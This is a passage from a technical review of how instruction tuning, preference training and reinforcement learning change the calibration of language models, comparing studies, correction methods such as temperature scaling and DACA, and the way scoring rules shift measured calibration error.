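Correcting with *T* = 2.5 lowered ECE in 42 of the 57 subjects and raised it in the other 15. It raised ECE in all 12 subjects where the uncorrected ECE was below 0.11, but in only three of the remaining 45.

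The likely reason is that the model does well in the subjects with low ECE, so its high confidence there is mostly justified. If a model is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.94, lowering that confidence to 0.61 replaces slight overconfidence with severe underconfidence. Small differences between subjects are unreliable because MMLU averages fewer than 300 questions per subject, but a rise in ECE from 0.055 to 0.157 is too large to dismiss.

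Choosing a separate temperature for each subject would solve this if there were enough questions with known answers. He et al. used five per subject, which was too few. In High School Physics, the temperature that best fitted those five raised ECE from 0.223 to 0.293. A model can easily get four out of five questions right in a subject where its true accuracy is 50%, which makes the fitted temperature much too low.

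Using more questions from other tests is not a reliable substitute. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures on a mix of three exam datasets and applied them to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022 for Vicuna-7B but only from 0.133 to 0.116 for OLMo 2 7B, although the same temperature had more than halved OLMo's error on the original mix.

### Letting the base model set the temperature

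The method that He and colleagues propose uses the same five examples per subject to find the *T* that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to those of its base model. This lowered ECE in 49 of the 57 subjects, including High School Psychology and Marketing, where *T* = 2.5 had made calibration worse. The method depends on access to a well-calibrated base model.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, developed a version that needs no correct answers. They also found a flaw in matching the two models on every question. Suppose the tuned model gives B 0.94 and the other three options 0.02 each, while the base model ranks A highest and gives B only 0.20. B stays above 0.25 in the tuned model at any finite temperature, so the closest match to 0.20 is an infinite temperature, which gives all four options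 0.25. If enough questions are like this, *T* ends up far too high and the tuned model becomes underconfident.

The base model's 0.20 is also a poor guide to whether the tuned model's answer is right, since post-training may have improved that answer. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option. They call the method Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, or DACA.

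| Tuned model | Test | Uncorrected ECE | ECE with DACA | ECE with *T* set from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |

MedMCQA consists of questions from medical entrance exams. On MMLU, DACA does slightly better than a temperature fitted to known answers, probably because each subject has few questions for fitting it.

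DACA even worked on GPT-4o, whose base model is not public. With Google's Gemma 3 12B base model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070. Gemma provides an outside estimate of how hard the questions are, not the forecasts GPT-4o had before post-training, so a successful correction does not mean that those forecasts have been recovered.

Better evidence that the ranking survives comes from a series of public models built on Llama 3.1 8B, released after successive stages of training. Luo and colleagues tested each one on MedMCQA, with these results:

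| Training so far | ECE | ECE with DACA | Brier score | Brier score with DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| + DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| + verifiable rewards | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO made calibration much worse, but after correction the three Brier scores are nearly identical. This suggests that DPO mostly distorted the scale of the model's confidence scores and did little damage to its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table has no row for the base model, so we can't tell from it what supervised fine-tuning had already changed.

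The last row fits poorly with the simplest form of the policy argument. Training with verifiable rewards most closely matches the calculation in which the best policy always gives the likelier answer, yet this stage hardly changed the ECE. The rewarded tasks may have been too unlike medical exam questions for the effect to carry over.

The correction helps the insurer with the 0.9 threshold. Luo and colleagues found that, for every threshold from 0.55 to 0.95, the answers above it were more accurate after correction. Part of this gain comes from the correction lowering confidence, so that fewer answers clear the same threshold. An insurer with enough past claims to check could get a similar effect by raising its threshold on the uncorrected confidence scores.

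DACA does not always find a good temperature, even when one exists. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* reports that DACA lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 27B on MMLU only from 0.238 to 0.168, while a temperature fitted to known answers lowered it to 0.052. For Llama 3.1 8B, DACA lowered the MMLU ECE from 0.108 to 0.078, while the fitted temperature lowered it to 0.015.

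The same paper offers an explanation from a layer-by-layer comparison of the tuned Llama model and its base model. On questions where the two agreed, their intermediate predictions were almost the same, and the tuned model just ended up more confident. On questions where they disagreed, the predictions diverged sharply at one of the middle layers. The idea that post-training changes only the scale fits the questions where the models agreed well. On the others, which DACA leaves out, post-training changed how the model reached its answer.

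In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that tuned and base models disagreed on a median of 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% in MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems. Their method includes these questions but gives each one more weight when the tuned model's choice is also plausible under its base model and several other base models. On MedMCQA, the average ECE over 12 tuned models was 0.319 without correction, 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with the new method. On MathQA, the averages over seven models were 0.264, 0.078 and 0.057.

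Neither method did well outside exam questions. When six tuned models classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the average ECE was 0.166 with DACA and 0.151 with the newer method, meaning that the corrected confidence was still off by about 15 to 17 percentage points on average. The study does not report the error at the best possible temperature, so it is unclear whether a better temperature existed or whether no single temperature would have been enough.

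## The case that the effect depends on the recipe and the task

Both views described so far start from the premise that ECE usually rises after post-training, and differ over what a high ECE means. But several studies found no rise, or a fall, for some models on some tests. Post-training can mean one pass over about 11,000 replies written by volunteers or a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and there is no obvious reason why such different procedures should move calibration in the same direction.

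Reported gains in calibration need as much checking as reported losses, though. ECE can fall because a model became more accurate while staying just as confident, or because the base model was underconfident and tuning raised its confidence. Some papers also use "base" for a model that has already been post-trained. Other gains appear only when models state their confidence as a number, so they are weak evidence about token probabilities.

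### One tuned model, two exams, opposite results

Tuning can improve a model's calibration on one exam and worsen it on another. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on Tulu 3 and OpenHermes, two of the datasets from the earlier label-smoothing experiments. They tested the tuned models on two translated exams, MMLU-ProX (29 languages, up to ten options per question) and GlobalMMLU (42 languages, four options per question). The table shows ECE after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

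| Model | Tuning data | MMLU-ProX, base | MMLU-ProX, tuned | GlobalMMLU, base | GlobalMMLU, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.185 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.051 | 0.317 |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu 3 | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
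| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.071 |

Calibration got worse after tuning in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two exceptions are tuned Mistral models on MMLU-ProX, and calibration got worse for both on GlobalMMLU. Whether these two models are better or worse calibrated than their base model therefore depends on the test.

The two gains are small and probably came from higher accuracy. Mistral's accuracy on MMLU-ProX rose from 23.8% to 27.5% with OpenHermes and to 31.2% with Tulu 3. Its probabilities also became more concentrated on a few options, so its confidence probably rose too, but by less than its accuracy. On a variant of calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, the error barely fell with OpenHermes (from 0.118 to 0.116) and rose with Tulu 3 (to 0.123).

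Mistral's base model was also poorly calibrated on MMLU-ProX. On GlobalMMLU, where all three base models had an ECE of about 0.05 or less, every tuned version was worse calibrated. But tuning does not always help a poorly calibrated model. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.143 on MMLU-ProX before tuning and still got slightly worse.

The same experiments give stronger evidence that the recipe matters. When Huang and colleagues added label smoothing to the OpenHermes run, the tuned Gemma model's ECE on GlobalMMLU fell from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly below the base model's 0.051. Accuracy was 37.0% with smoothing and 37.2% without. This shows that supervised tuning on this dataset need not make a model less calibrated, though it does not identify what causes the calibration loss without smoothing.

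### Training data and repeated passes

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues compared recipes by tuning one base model, Meta's LLaMA-7B, in several ways. They used two instruction datasets, cut to the same size:

- Alpaca, which OpenAI's GPT-3 generated from 175 seed tasks written by people
- OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, from which they took about 11,000 English exchanges

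They trained for three epochs (passes over the data) and measured ECE after each. Besides MMLU, they tested how well each model predicted the next token in ordinary text and the first token of names in Wikipedia passages.

Full fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm to calibration. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its ECE rose quickly in later epochs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that OpenAssistant did less harm because its replies are more varied, and a plot of the replies' meanings shows Alpaca's grouped in clusters. But the datasets also differ in authorship and style, and the experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

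The number of passes might matter because the model may have memorised particular replies by the second or third pass. By the log-loss argument, it can then lower the loss by giving those replies a probability close to 1. If that certainty carries over to new questions, the model becomes overconfident. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they do attribute the decline to the model fitting its small dataset.

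Their results with LoRA are consistent with this. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, which limits how far the model can move from its starting point. With LoRA, further epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001. After its first epoch, even the Alpaca model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, which makes it harder to attribute the damage under full fine-tuning to the Alpaca data alone.

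However, Zhu and colleagues gave every model a prompt with an added instruction, and they suggest that the first-epoch gains may have come from the tuned model learning to follow instructions. If so, the tuned model handled the prompt better, with no change in how well it could judge its own knowledge.

They also found that RLHF did no significant further harm, but this is weak evidence about RLHF as companies practise it. The preferences came from GPT-4, not people, and it ranked replies written by language models. RLHF started from a model already trained for three epochs on Alpaca, the most damaging recipe in the study. The RLHF stage also used LoRA, which had limited the damage from supervised tuning and may have done the same here. A single 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023, tuned on small datasets, is also a narrow basis for a claim about current post-training.

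### Training on the task's own labels

Supervised tuning on the same kind of question as the test produces a larger gain. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to output the correct label immediately. Reinforcement learning with GRPO let the model reason first and gave a reward of 1 if the final label was correct and 0 otherwise.

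They took 500 training questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and trained a separate set of models on 500 messages from OpenAI Moderation, to be classified as safe or unsafe. OpenBookQA and XSTest are related tests that supplied no training examples. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are:

| Test | Start: accuracy | Start: ECE | Supervised: accuracy | Supervised: ECE | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: ECE |
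|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.3% | 0.060 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6% | 0.072 | 91.8% | 0.043 | 94.4% | 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8% | 0.173 | 88.1% | 0.039 | 88.8% | 0.107 |
| XSTest | 83.6% | 0.155 | 86.8% | 0.068 | 86.2% | 0.135 |

On CommonsenseQA, GRPO lowered ECE by 0.020 and raised accuracy by 0.033. If a model is certain of every answer, its ECE equals its error rate, so raising its accuracy by 0.033 would lower its ECE by 0.033 with no change in confidence. The rise in accuracy is therefore enough to explain GRPO's small improvement in ECE, and Yaldiz and colleagues interpret it that way. Supervised tuning lowered ECE by 0.108 but raised accuracy by only 0.008, so most of that improvement in ECE must have come from changes in confidence.

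Supervised tuning also changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so it did not simply lower every confidence by the same amount. Yaldiz and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For the 8B model, this rose from 0.716 to 0.834 on OpenAI Moderation and from 0.656 to 0.713 on XSTest. For the smallest model, it fell slightly on XSTest, from 0.686 to 0.665.

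Ordinary chat tuning often uses the same log loss, also called cross-entropy, but applies it to different tokens. In this experiment, the model trained on a single label, and the probability of that label was also the confidence score, so log loss pulled the measured confidence directly towards accuracy.

In a chat dataset, most of the loss comes from wording. In the earlier calculation, moving an answer's confidence from 0.70 to the correct 0.60 reduced the loss by about 0.023 per question. Spread over a 200-token reply, that is roughly 0.0001 per token, far less than the reduction available from learning the preferred style. Many chat examples contain no lettered answer, so the probabilities of A to D can change as a side effect, with nothing in the training to correct them. This would explain how supervised tuning can harm calibration in the label-smoothing study and improve it here. It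 is also consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that training preference-tuned models on exam questions repaired their calibration.

Training with cross-entropy on labels does not guarantee calibration, however, as the overconfident image classifiers show. Five passes over 500 examples could easily have made the model memorise them. Yaldiz and colleagues used LoRA, which probably helped prevent this, but they chose the best-performing checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) on the test set, which inflates the results. The gains on OpenBookQA and XSTest are more convincing because none of the training data came from those tests.

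### When "base" means a tuned model

The "base model" that Yaldiz and colleagues start from was almost certainly already tuned. They prompt it to reason between special thinking markers and then give a single letter, a format that Qwen3 models learn in post-training. When they consider whether a well-calibrated starting model would change the result, they say it is hard to find a modern model that is "both instruction-tuned and well-calibrated". The name Qwen3-8B also suggests this, because the Qwen developers use it for the post-trained model and call the purely pre-trained version Qwen3-8B-Base.

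The fall from 0.168 to 0.060 came from repairing a tuned model that was already overconfident, possibly because of earlier post-training. The experiment therefore does not show post-training improving on the calibration of a purely pre-trained model, and counting it among cases that do would exaggerate how often that happens.

The GRPO result has the same limitation. The model was already overconfident before reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show whether this training would make a calibrated model overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that it would, because the reward keeps pushing up the probability of a correct label, but they leave testing this to future work.

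With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the 1.7B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.231, compared with 0.244 without it. A large improvement was unlikely because the penalty kept the model close to a starting model whose ECE was 0.299. The same penalty might protect calibration if the starting model were well calibrated.

### A letter written after reasoning

The comparison between supervised tuning and GRPO has another problem. The supervised model gave its label immediately, while the GRPO model reasoned first, so the two confidence scores come from different points in the reply.

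To investigate what the later score measures, Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 replies to each training question from the starting models and recorded the probability of the final label. On CommonsenseQA, this probability was above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of replies, depending on the model, whether or not the label was correct. GRPO therefore had almost no replies with moderate confidence to reward.

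Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different question, chosen because it led to a different label. On CommonsenseQA, the final label changed to match the substituted reasoning in 92% of cases for the smallest model and 99% for the largest. The models' confidence in the new label was still near its maximum. They conclude that the models copy the final label from the reasoning's conclusion without reassessing it.

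The model's doubt may instead appear in which conclusion its reasoning reaches. If *r* stands for one possible piece of reasoning, the overall probability of answer B is

$$P(B) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(B \mid r)$$

Suppose a model attempts a question ten times and concludes that the answer is B in seven attempts and D in three. Once an attempt has concluded B, the model gives the letter B a probability close to 1, but over all ten attempts the probability of B is about 0.7. A researcher who measures the probability of the answer letter after a single attempt will record near-certainty even if 0.7 is the right confidence.

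The gap between 0.060 and 0.148 on CommonsenseQA mixes the effects of the training method and of reasoning before answering. A fair comparison would have both models answer immediately, or average over many attempts for any model that reasons.

A model's confidence in its final answer letter can be informative if the model is trained for it. Yaldiz and colleagues kept GRPO for the reasoning but trained the letter separately, towards full confidence when it was correct and towards equal probabilities for all options when it was wrong. This lowered the 8B model's ECE from 0.148 to 0.106 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.049 to 0.018 on OpenBookQA. Giving this extra term more weight lowered the 1.7B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.244 to 0.043, while accuracy barely changed (from 73.7% to 73.4%). The near-certainty therefore depends on the training as well as on the position of the letter.

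### Entropy calibration is a different property

Another apparent gain concerns a property with a similar name. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy-calibrated if it finds its own writing as surprising, on average, as it finds human writing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}[-\ln \hat p(Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\ln \hat p(Y)]$$

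Here *p̂*(*Y*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *Y*. The left side is the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, and the right side is its log loss on human text. A model tends to write incoherently if its entropy is too high and to repeat itself if its entropy is too low.

Cao and colleagues had models continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer. A likely cause is that the model predicts each word from its own earlier output, so one odd word makes later odd words more likely. This is consistent with the finding that base models are well calibrated on short answers, since errors have little chance to build up in a reply of a few words.

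In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 families, instruction tuning reduced the excess of entropy over log loss, and some of the largest models ended up with too little entropy. Tuning reduced the excess both by lowering entropy and by raising the log loss on human text. For example, a hypothetical base model might have an entropy of 3.0 per token and a log loss of 2.6. If tuning changes both to 2.7, the model becomes perfectly entropy-calibrated but predicts human text less well than before.

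Entropy calibration does not depend on whether an answer is correct. Cao and colleagues derive it from ordinary calibration by replacing "right or wrong" with log loss and by requiring a match only on average, rather than at each confidence level. The second change makes the test much easier to pass. For example, a model might give half its answers at a confidence of 0.9 and get 60% of them right, and give the other half at 0.5 and get 80% right. Its average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.70, but its ECE would be 0.30. Better entropy calibration after tuning is therefore not evidence of a lower ECE.

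The measurements have weaknesses. Cao and colleagues generated text with the full models but computed its probabilities with compressed 4-bit versions, which could make a model's own text look slightly more surprising than it was. The Llama 3 family was an exception in that tuning seemed to increase the entropy error. They suspect that the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, was configured incorrectly. If they are right, the exception is not evidence about the effect of post-training.

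### Eight pairs on voice commands

The broadest set of mixed results comes from Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, which compares 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Intent classification means sorting a request into a fixed category, so that a voice assistant knows that "Set an alarm for 7am" is a request to set an alarm. They measured calibration on 500 requests from MASSIVE, a set with 60 categories. The study includes eight pairs of purely pre-trained and instruction-tuned models:

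| Pair | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Base Brier | Tuned Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.4% | 34.2% | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.6% | 58.0% | 0.098 | 0.207 | 0.189 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.2% | 65.0% | 0.220 | 0.085 | 0.228 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 62.4% | 0.173 | 0.066 | 0.153 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 29.6% | 0.157 | 0.179 | 0.153 | 0.218 |
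| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.4% | 43.8% | 0.380 | 0.448 | 0.324 | 0.370 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 64.2% | 0.396 | 0.329 | 0.316 | 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 65.0% | 62.2% | 0.171 | 0.249 | 0.188 | 0.251 |

ECE rose in five pairs and fell in three. Tuning looks worse by the Brier score, which deteriorated in six pairs and improved by at most 0.016. A reader who saw only the Brier scores would hardly call the effect mixed, though the Brier score is not a purer test of calibration than ECE.

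With 500 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.04, because each bin's accuracy is estimated from only 50 answers. The rise in ECE from 0.157 to 0.179 for Llama 3.2 1B could easily be chance, but the fall from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5 3B is too large to be chance. The requests were the first 500 in the test set, not a random sample. The tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B model has an accuracy of 58.0% in the calibration results but 46.9% elsewhere in the same paper, so its calibration figures deserve some caution.

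The confidence score is a bigger problem. Ganesh and colleagues let each model write its answer freely and calculated its confidence by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.90 for a one-token label but only 0.73 for a three-token label. The score also falls if the model splits its probability between "alarm query" and "alarm_query", even though both name the same category. Tuning a model to follow formatting instructions could therefore raise this score without changing how well the model identifies the category.

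The base models' calibration errors were not all overconfidence. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 31.2% of requests but had an ECE of 0.396. A model that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE above its error rate, so at least 0.084 of this ECE must come from bins where the model was underconfident. Its improvement after tuning may therefore mean only that it became less underconfident.

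Tuning affected Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral-7B differently, but the cause could be their starting points rather than their recipes. Their base models had nearly the same ECE, 0.173 and 0.171, and their tuned versions were almost equally accurate, yet tuning lowered Qwen's ECE to 0.066 and raised Mistral's to 0.249. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so if Qwen's base model was underconfident and Mistral's was not, the same increase in confidence could have improved Qwen's calibration and worsened Mistral's. The three pairs that improved were also among the four with the highest base ECE, where underconfidence would leave the most room for improvement. To tell the two explanations apart, Ganesh and colleagues would have to report each model's average confidence next to its accuracy.

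## Answer letters and solved examples in the prompt

Some base models in the voice-command study may have looked underconfident because they could word the same answer in several ways. The standard multiple-choice test has a similar weakness. If a model gives the token B a probability of 0.21 after "Answer:", it may be giving B a low chance of being correct, or it may just be unlikely to reply with a bare letter. In ordinary text, "Answer:" can precede a line break, a full sentence or the wording of an option, and a base model spreads its probability over all of these.

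The choice between raw and normalised letter probabilities can therefore decide which model looks better calibrated. Suppose a base model gives the probabilities in the first column on every question of a test, and its tuned version gives those in the second:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Probability of all four letters together | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Raw probability of the top letter | 0.21 | 0.93 |
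| Gap between raw confidence and accuracy | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Normalised probability of the top letter | 0.21/0.30 = 0.70 | 0.93/0.99 = 0.94 |
| Gap between normalised confidence and accuracy | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Post-training more than halved the calibration error when measured by raw probability, but it made a perfectly calibrated model overconfident by 0.22 when measured by normalised probability. The results differ because the base model's score depends on the scoring rule. The tuned model's score hardly changes, because nearly all its probability is on the answer letters.

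The base model's letters don't need to be as unlikely as in this example. If they hold a share *m* of the probability, and the base model is perfectly calibrated after normalising, its raw gap is 0.70 × (1 − *m*). That is larger than the tuned model's 0.21 whenever

$$0.70\,(1-m) > 0.21 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m < 0.70$$

The tuned model looks better by raw probability when the base model puts more than 30% of its probability on anything other than an answer letter.

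### Base models with and without solved examples

He and colleagues tested this before correcting temperatures. They compared Llama and Llama 2 base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. The seven tasks included MMLU, logic puzzles, sentence completion, toxic comments and film reviews, all rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Each model answered with no solved examples in the prompt and with five, or fewer where five would not fit.

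They also used two label formats, "A" and "(A)". With the second, the prompt ended in an opening bracket, so a letter was the obvious next token. They measured confidence as the raw probability of the most likely letter.

On MMLU with plain "A" labels and no examples, the base models were underconfident and had a high ECE. They gave the answer letters little of the total probability, as in the table above. With five examples, they gave the letters more, and their confidence matched their accuracy well. The examples made less difference with "(A)" labels, as one would expect if the bracket had already made the models likely to reply with a letter.

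The tuned models were overconfident on MMLU with either label, with or without examples. Including five examples in the prompt changed how likely the models were to begin their answers with a letter but barely improved their calibration. Averaged over all tasks and both labels, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. In the larger models, tuning reduced accuracy only slightly or improved it, but the difference in calibration remained.

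On some tasks, when the prompt contained no solved examples, the tuned model could have a lower ECE than its base model if the base model was underconfident. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, the tuned models were well calibrated without examples but no longer so when five were added. A researcher who tested HellaSwag only without examples, and only with raw probabilities, could have reported that post-training improved calibration.

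The choice of examples also affects measured calibration. He et al. tried three different sets of examples, and the ECE of the large base models changed least. Tuned models stayed overconfident overall, but their results sometimes varied a lot between sets. A single five-shot ECE for a tuned model is therefore less precise than it looks.

A single solved example may be enough to show a model the answer format. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that one example with lettered options raised the combined probability of the answer choices to nearly 100% in every model tested. Two tuned models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's FLAN-T5, reached that level without an example. A zero-shot test that uses raw probabilities therefore puts base models at a disadvantage, and adding one example mostly removes it.

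### Splitting a probability into format and answer

He and colleagues describe the problem with a formula. Let *F* be the format of a reply, such as starting directly with a letter. If every possible reply has exactly one format, the probability of a reply *y* to a question *x* is

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{P(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}} \times \underbrace{P(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

In the worked example, the base model's raw confidence of 0.21 is the product of the answer part, 0.70, and the format part, 0.30. For the tuned model, the product is 0.94 × 0.99 = 0.93. Ideally, post-training would raise the format part from 0.30 to 0.99 and leave the answer part at 0.70. The raw confidence would then be 0.69, close to the accuracy of 0.72.

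He et al. argue that real post-training changes both parts. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and again after RLHF, as well as a Llama 2 model they fine-tuned themselves. Confidence on MMLU rose at every stage, regardless of changes in accuracy or the preferred format.

Their explanation starts from log loss, which turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log P(y \mid x) = -\log P(y \mid x, F) - \log P(F \mid x)$$

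Each training example contains one reply in one format, so the loss on that example falls when the model's probability for either the format or the answer moves towards 1. The loss does not distinguish confidence in the format from confidence in the answer. Preference data has a similar problem. If two replies have the same format and people prefer the more accurate one, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, however wide it already is.

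This explanation is incomplete for supervised fine-tuning. Pre-training text also has only one continuation at each point, yet training on it with log loss leaves base models well calibrated. To become overconfident, the fine-tuned model would also have to memorise its training replies or answer harder questions with the level of confidence that suited the training questions.

### Training on the format alone

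He and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn the format without losing its calibration. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to say whether two questions are duplicates. Three versions of the model used the same data and differed only in which tokens counted towards the loss:

- Format: only the opening bracket
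- Choice: only the letter
- Mixed: both

To keep the model from overfitting, they used LoRA and varied the brackets and labels, for instance with square brackets or numbers.

They tested all three versions on MMLU. Without solved examples, the format version had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model did with five. It was also more likely than before to start its reply with a bracket. The choice and mixed versions were overconfident, like ordinary tuned models.

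This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released models, because the three versions differ only in the tokens they learned from. Training on the letter itself made one version overconfident, which should not have happened if post-training changed only a model's willingness to reply with a letter. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning can teach a format and leave calibration nearly intact.

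The experiment was small, used one model from 2023, and separated the two parts only roughly. Training on the bracket also changed the probability of the letters, and vice versa. He and colleagues call the method a proof of concept because an open-ended answer has no single token that marks its format.

The result for the choice version seems to conflict with the experiment in which Yaldiz and colleagues lowered ECE by training on answer labels. The reason may be that Yaldiz and colleagues tested on questions much like the training questions, whereas an exam in 57 subjects has little in common with spotting duplicates. A model that learned to be confident on an easy two-option task may stay confident on harder questions with four options.

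### The comparison with normalised probabilities

Normalising can also remove the format part, without adding examples. *Mind the Gap* (2025) normalised the results of 15 models on the 14,042 MMLU test questions, including four base models with a tuned partner. It reports top-answer ECE with no solved examples in the prompt.

The study's main subject is a detail of how software splits text into tokens. To Llama 3.1, "D" and "D with a space before it" are two different tokens. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the researcher reads the letter tokens that include the space. If the prompt already ends with a space, the researcher reads the bare letters. Published studies do both, and the choice affects ECE:

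| Model | Base, space in letter token | Tuned, space in letter token | Base, space in prompt | Tuned, space in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.017 | 0.204 | 0.074 | 0.203 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.005 | 0.120 | 0.014 | 0.128 |

These base models were well calibrated without any examples, especially when the letter token included the space. For Llama 3.1 8B, five examples lowered the ECE only from 0.005 to 0.004. This supports the view that solved examples help base models mainly by making the answer format clear. The underconfidence that He and colleagues saw in the zero-shot test probably came from raw scoring, though they used older models.

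All four tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models under both conventions, so normalising did not remove the loss. The tuned models received their questions in a chat template with the reply already started as "Answer:", so their inputs differed from those of the base models.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Post-training raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.033 (a factor of 7.5) or by 0.016 (a factor of 1.6), depending on the space. Such ratios are unreliable when the base model's ECE is close to zero, as with the tenfold increase in the GPT-4 report.

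When the loss of calibration is small, the placement of the space can determine whether calibration appears to get worse or better. On HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 0.049 before tuning to 0.064 after it when the space was in the prompt, but fell from 0.026 to 0.019 when the space was in the letter token. Differences this small may partly be chance, and post-training evidently did little to the model's calibration on this test with either placement.

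### How far scoring can move a tuned model's ECE

In the worked example, only the base model's score depended on the scoring rule. Tuned models can be just as sensitive, as Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found in an audit of five tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on five datasets with five prompts, which makes 125 combinations of 500 questions each. For every combination they computed ECE from raw and from normalised probabilities, and recorded the absolute difference:

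| Prompt | Mean difference | Median difference | Share of combinations above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.135 | 0.028 | 24% |
| Instruction before the question | 0.085 | 0.056 | 4% |
| Three solved examples | 0.247 | 0.204 | 52% |
| Different reply format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 24% |
| No instruction | 0.107 | 0.047 | 16% |
| All prompts | 0.149 | 0.065 | 24% |

The mean difference of 0.149 is more than twice the increase in ECE that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The median is 0.065, so a minority of very large differences pulls up the mean. The largest occurred when Mistral-7B classified film reviews as positive or negative with the changed reply format. Its ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones, probably because the model classified about nine in ten reviews correctly while giving the label almost no probability as the first token.

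Solved examples made the difference larger here, although they had made base models more likely to reply with a letter. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that the probability spread to letters from the examples and to words that begin reasoning. If the examples use the same letters as the question, only the second part of this explanation works, because normalising counts every valid letter. So some tuned models must have put a lot of probability on tokens that were not valid answers, even after seeing three questions answered with a valid letter.

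The audit's main analysis shows that two studies of the same tuned model can report very different ECEs only because they use different scoring rules. It includes no base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training raised or lowered the ECE of any of these models. The published differences are absolute values, so they don't show which rule usually gives the higher ECE.

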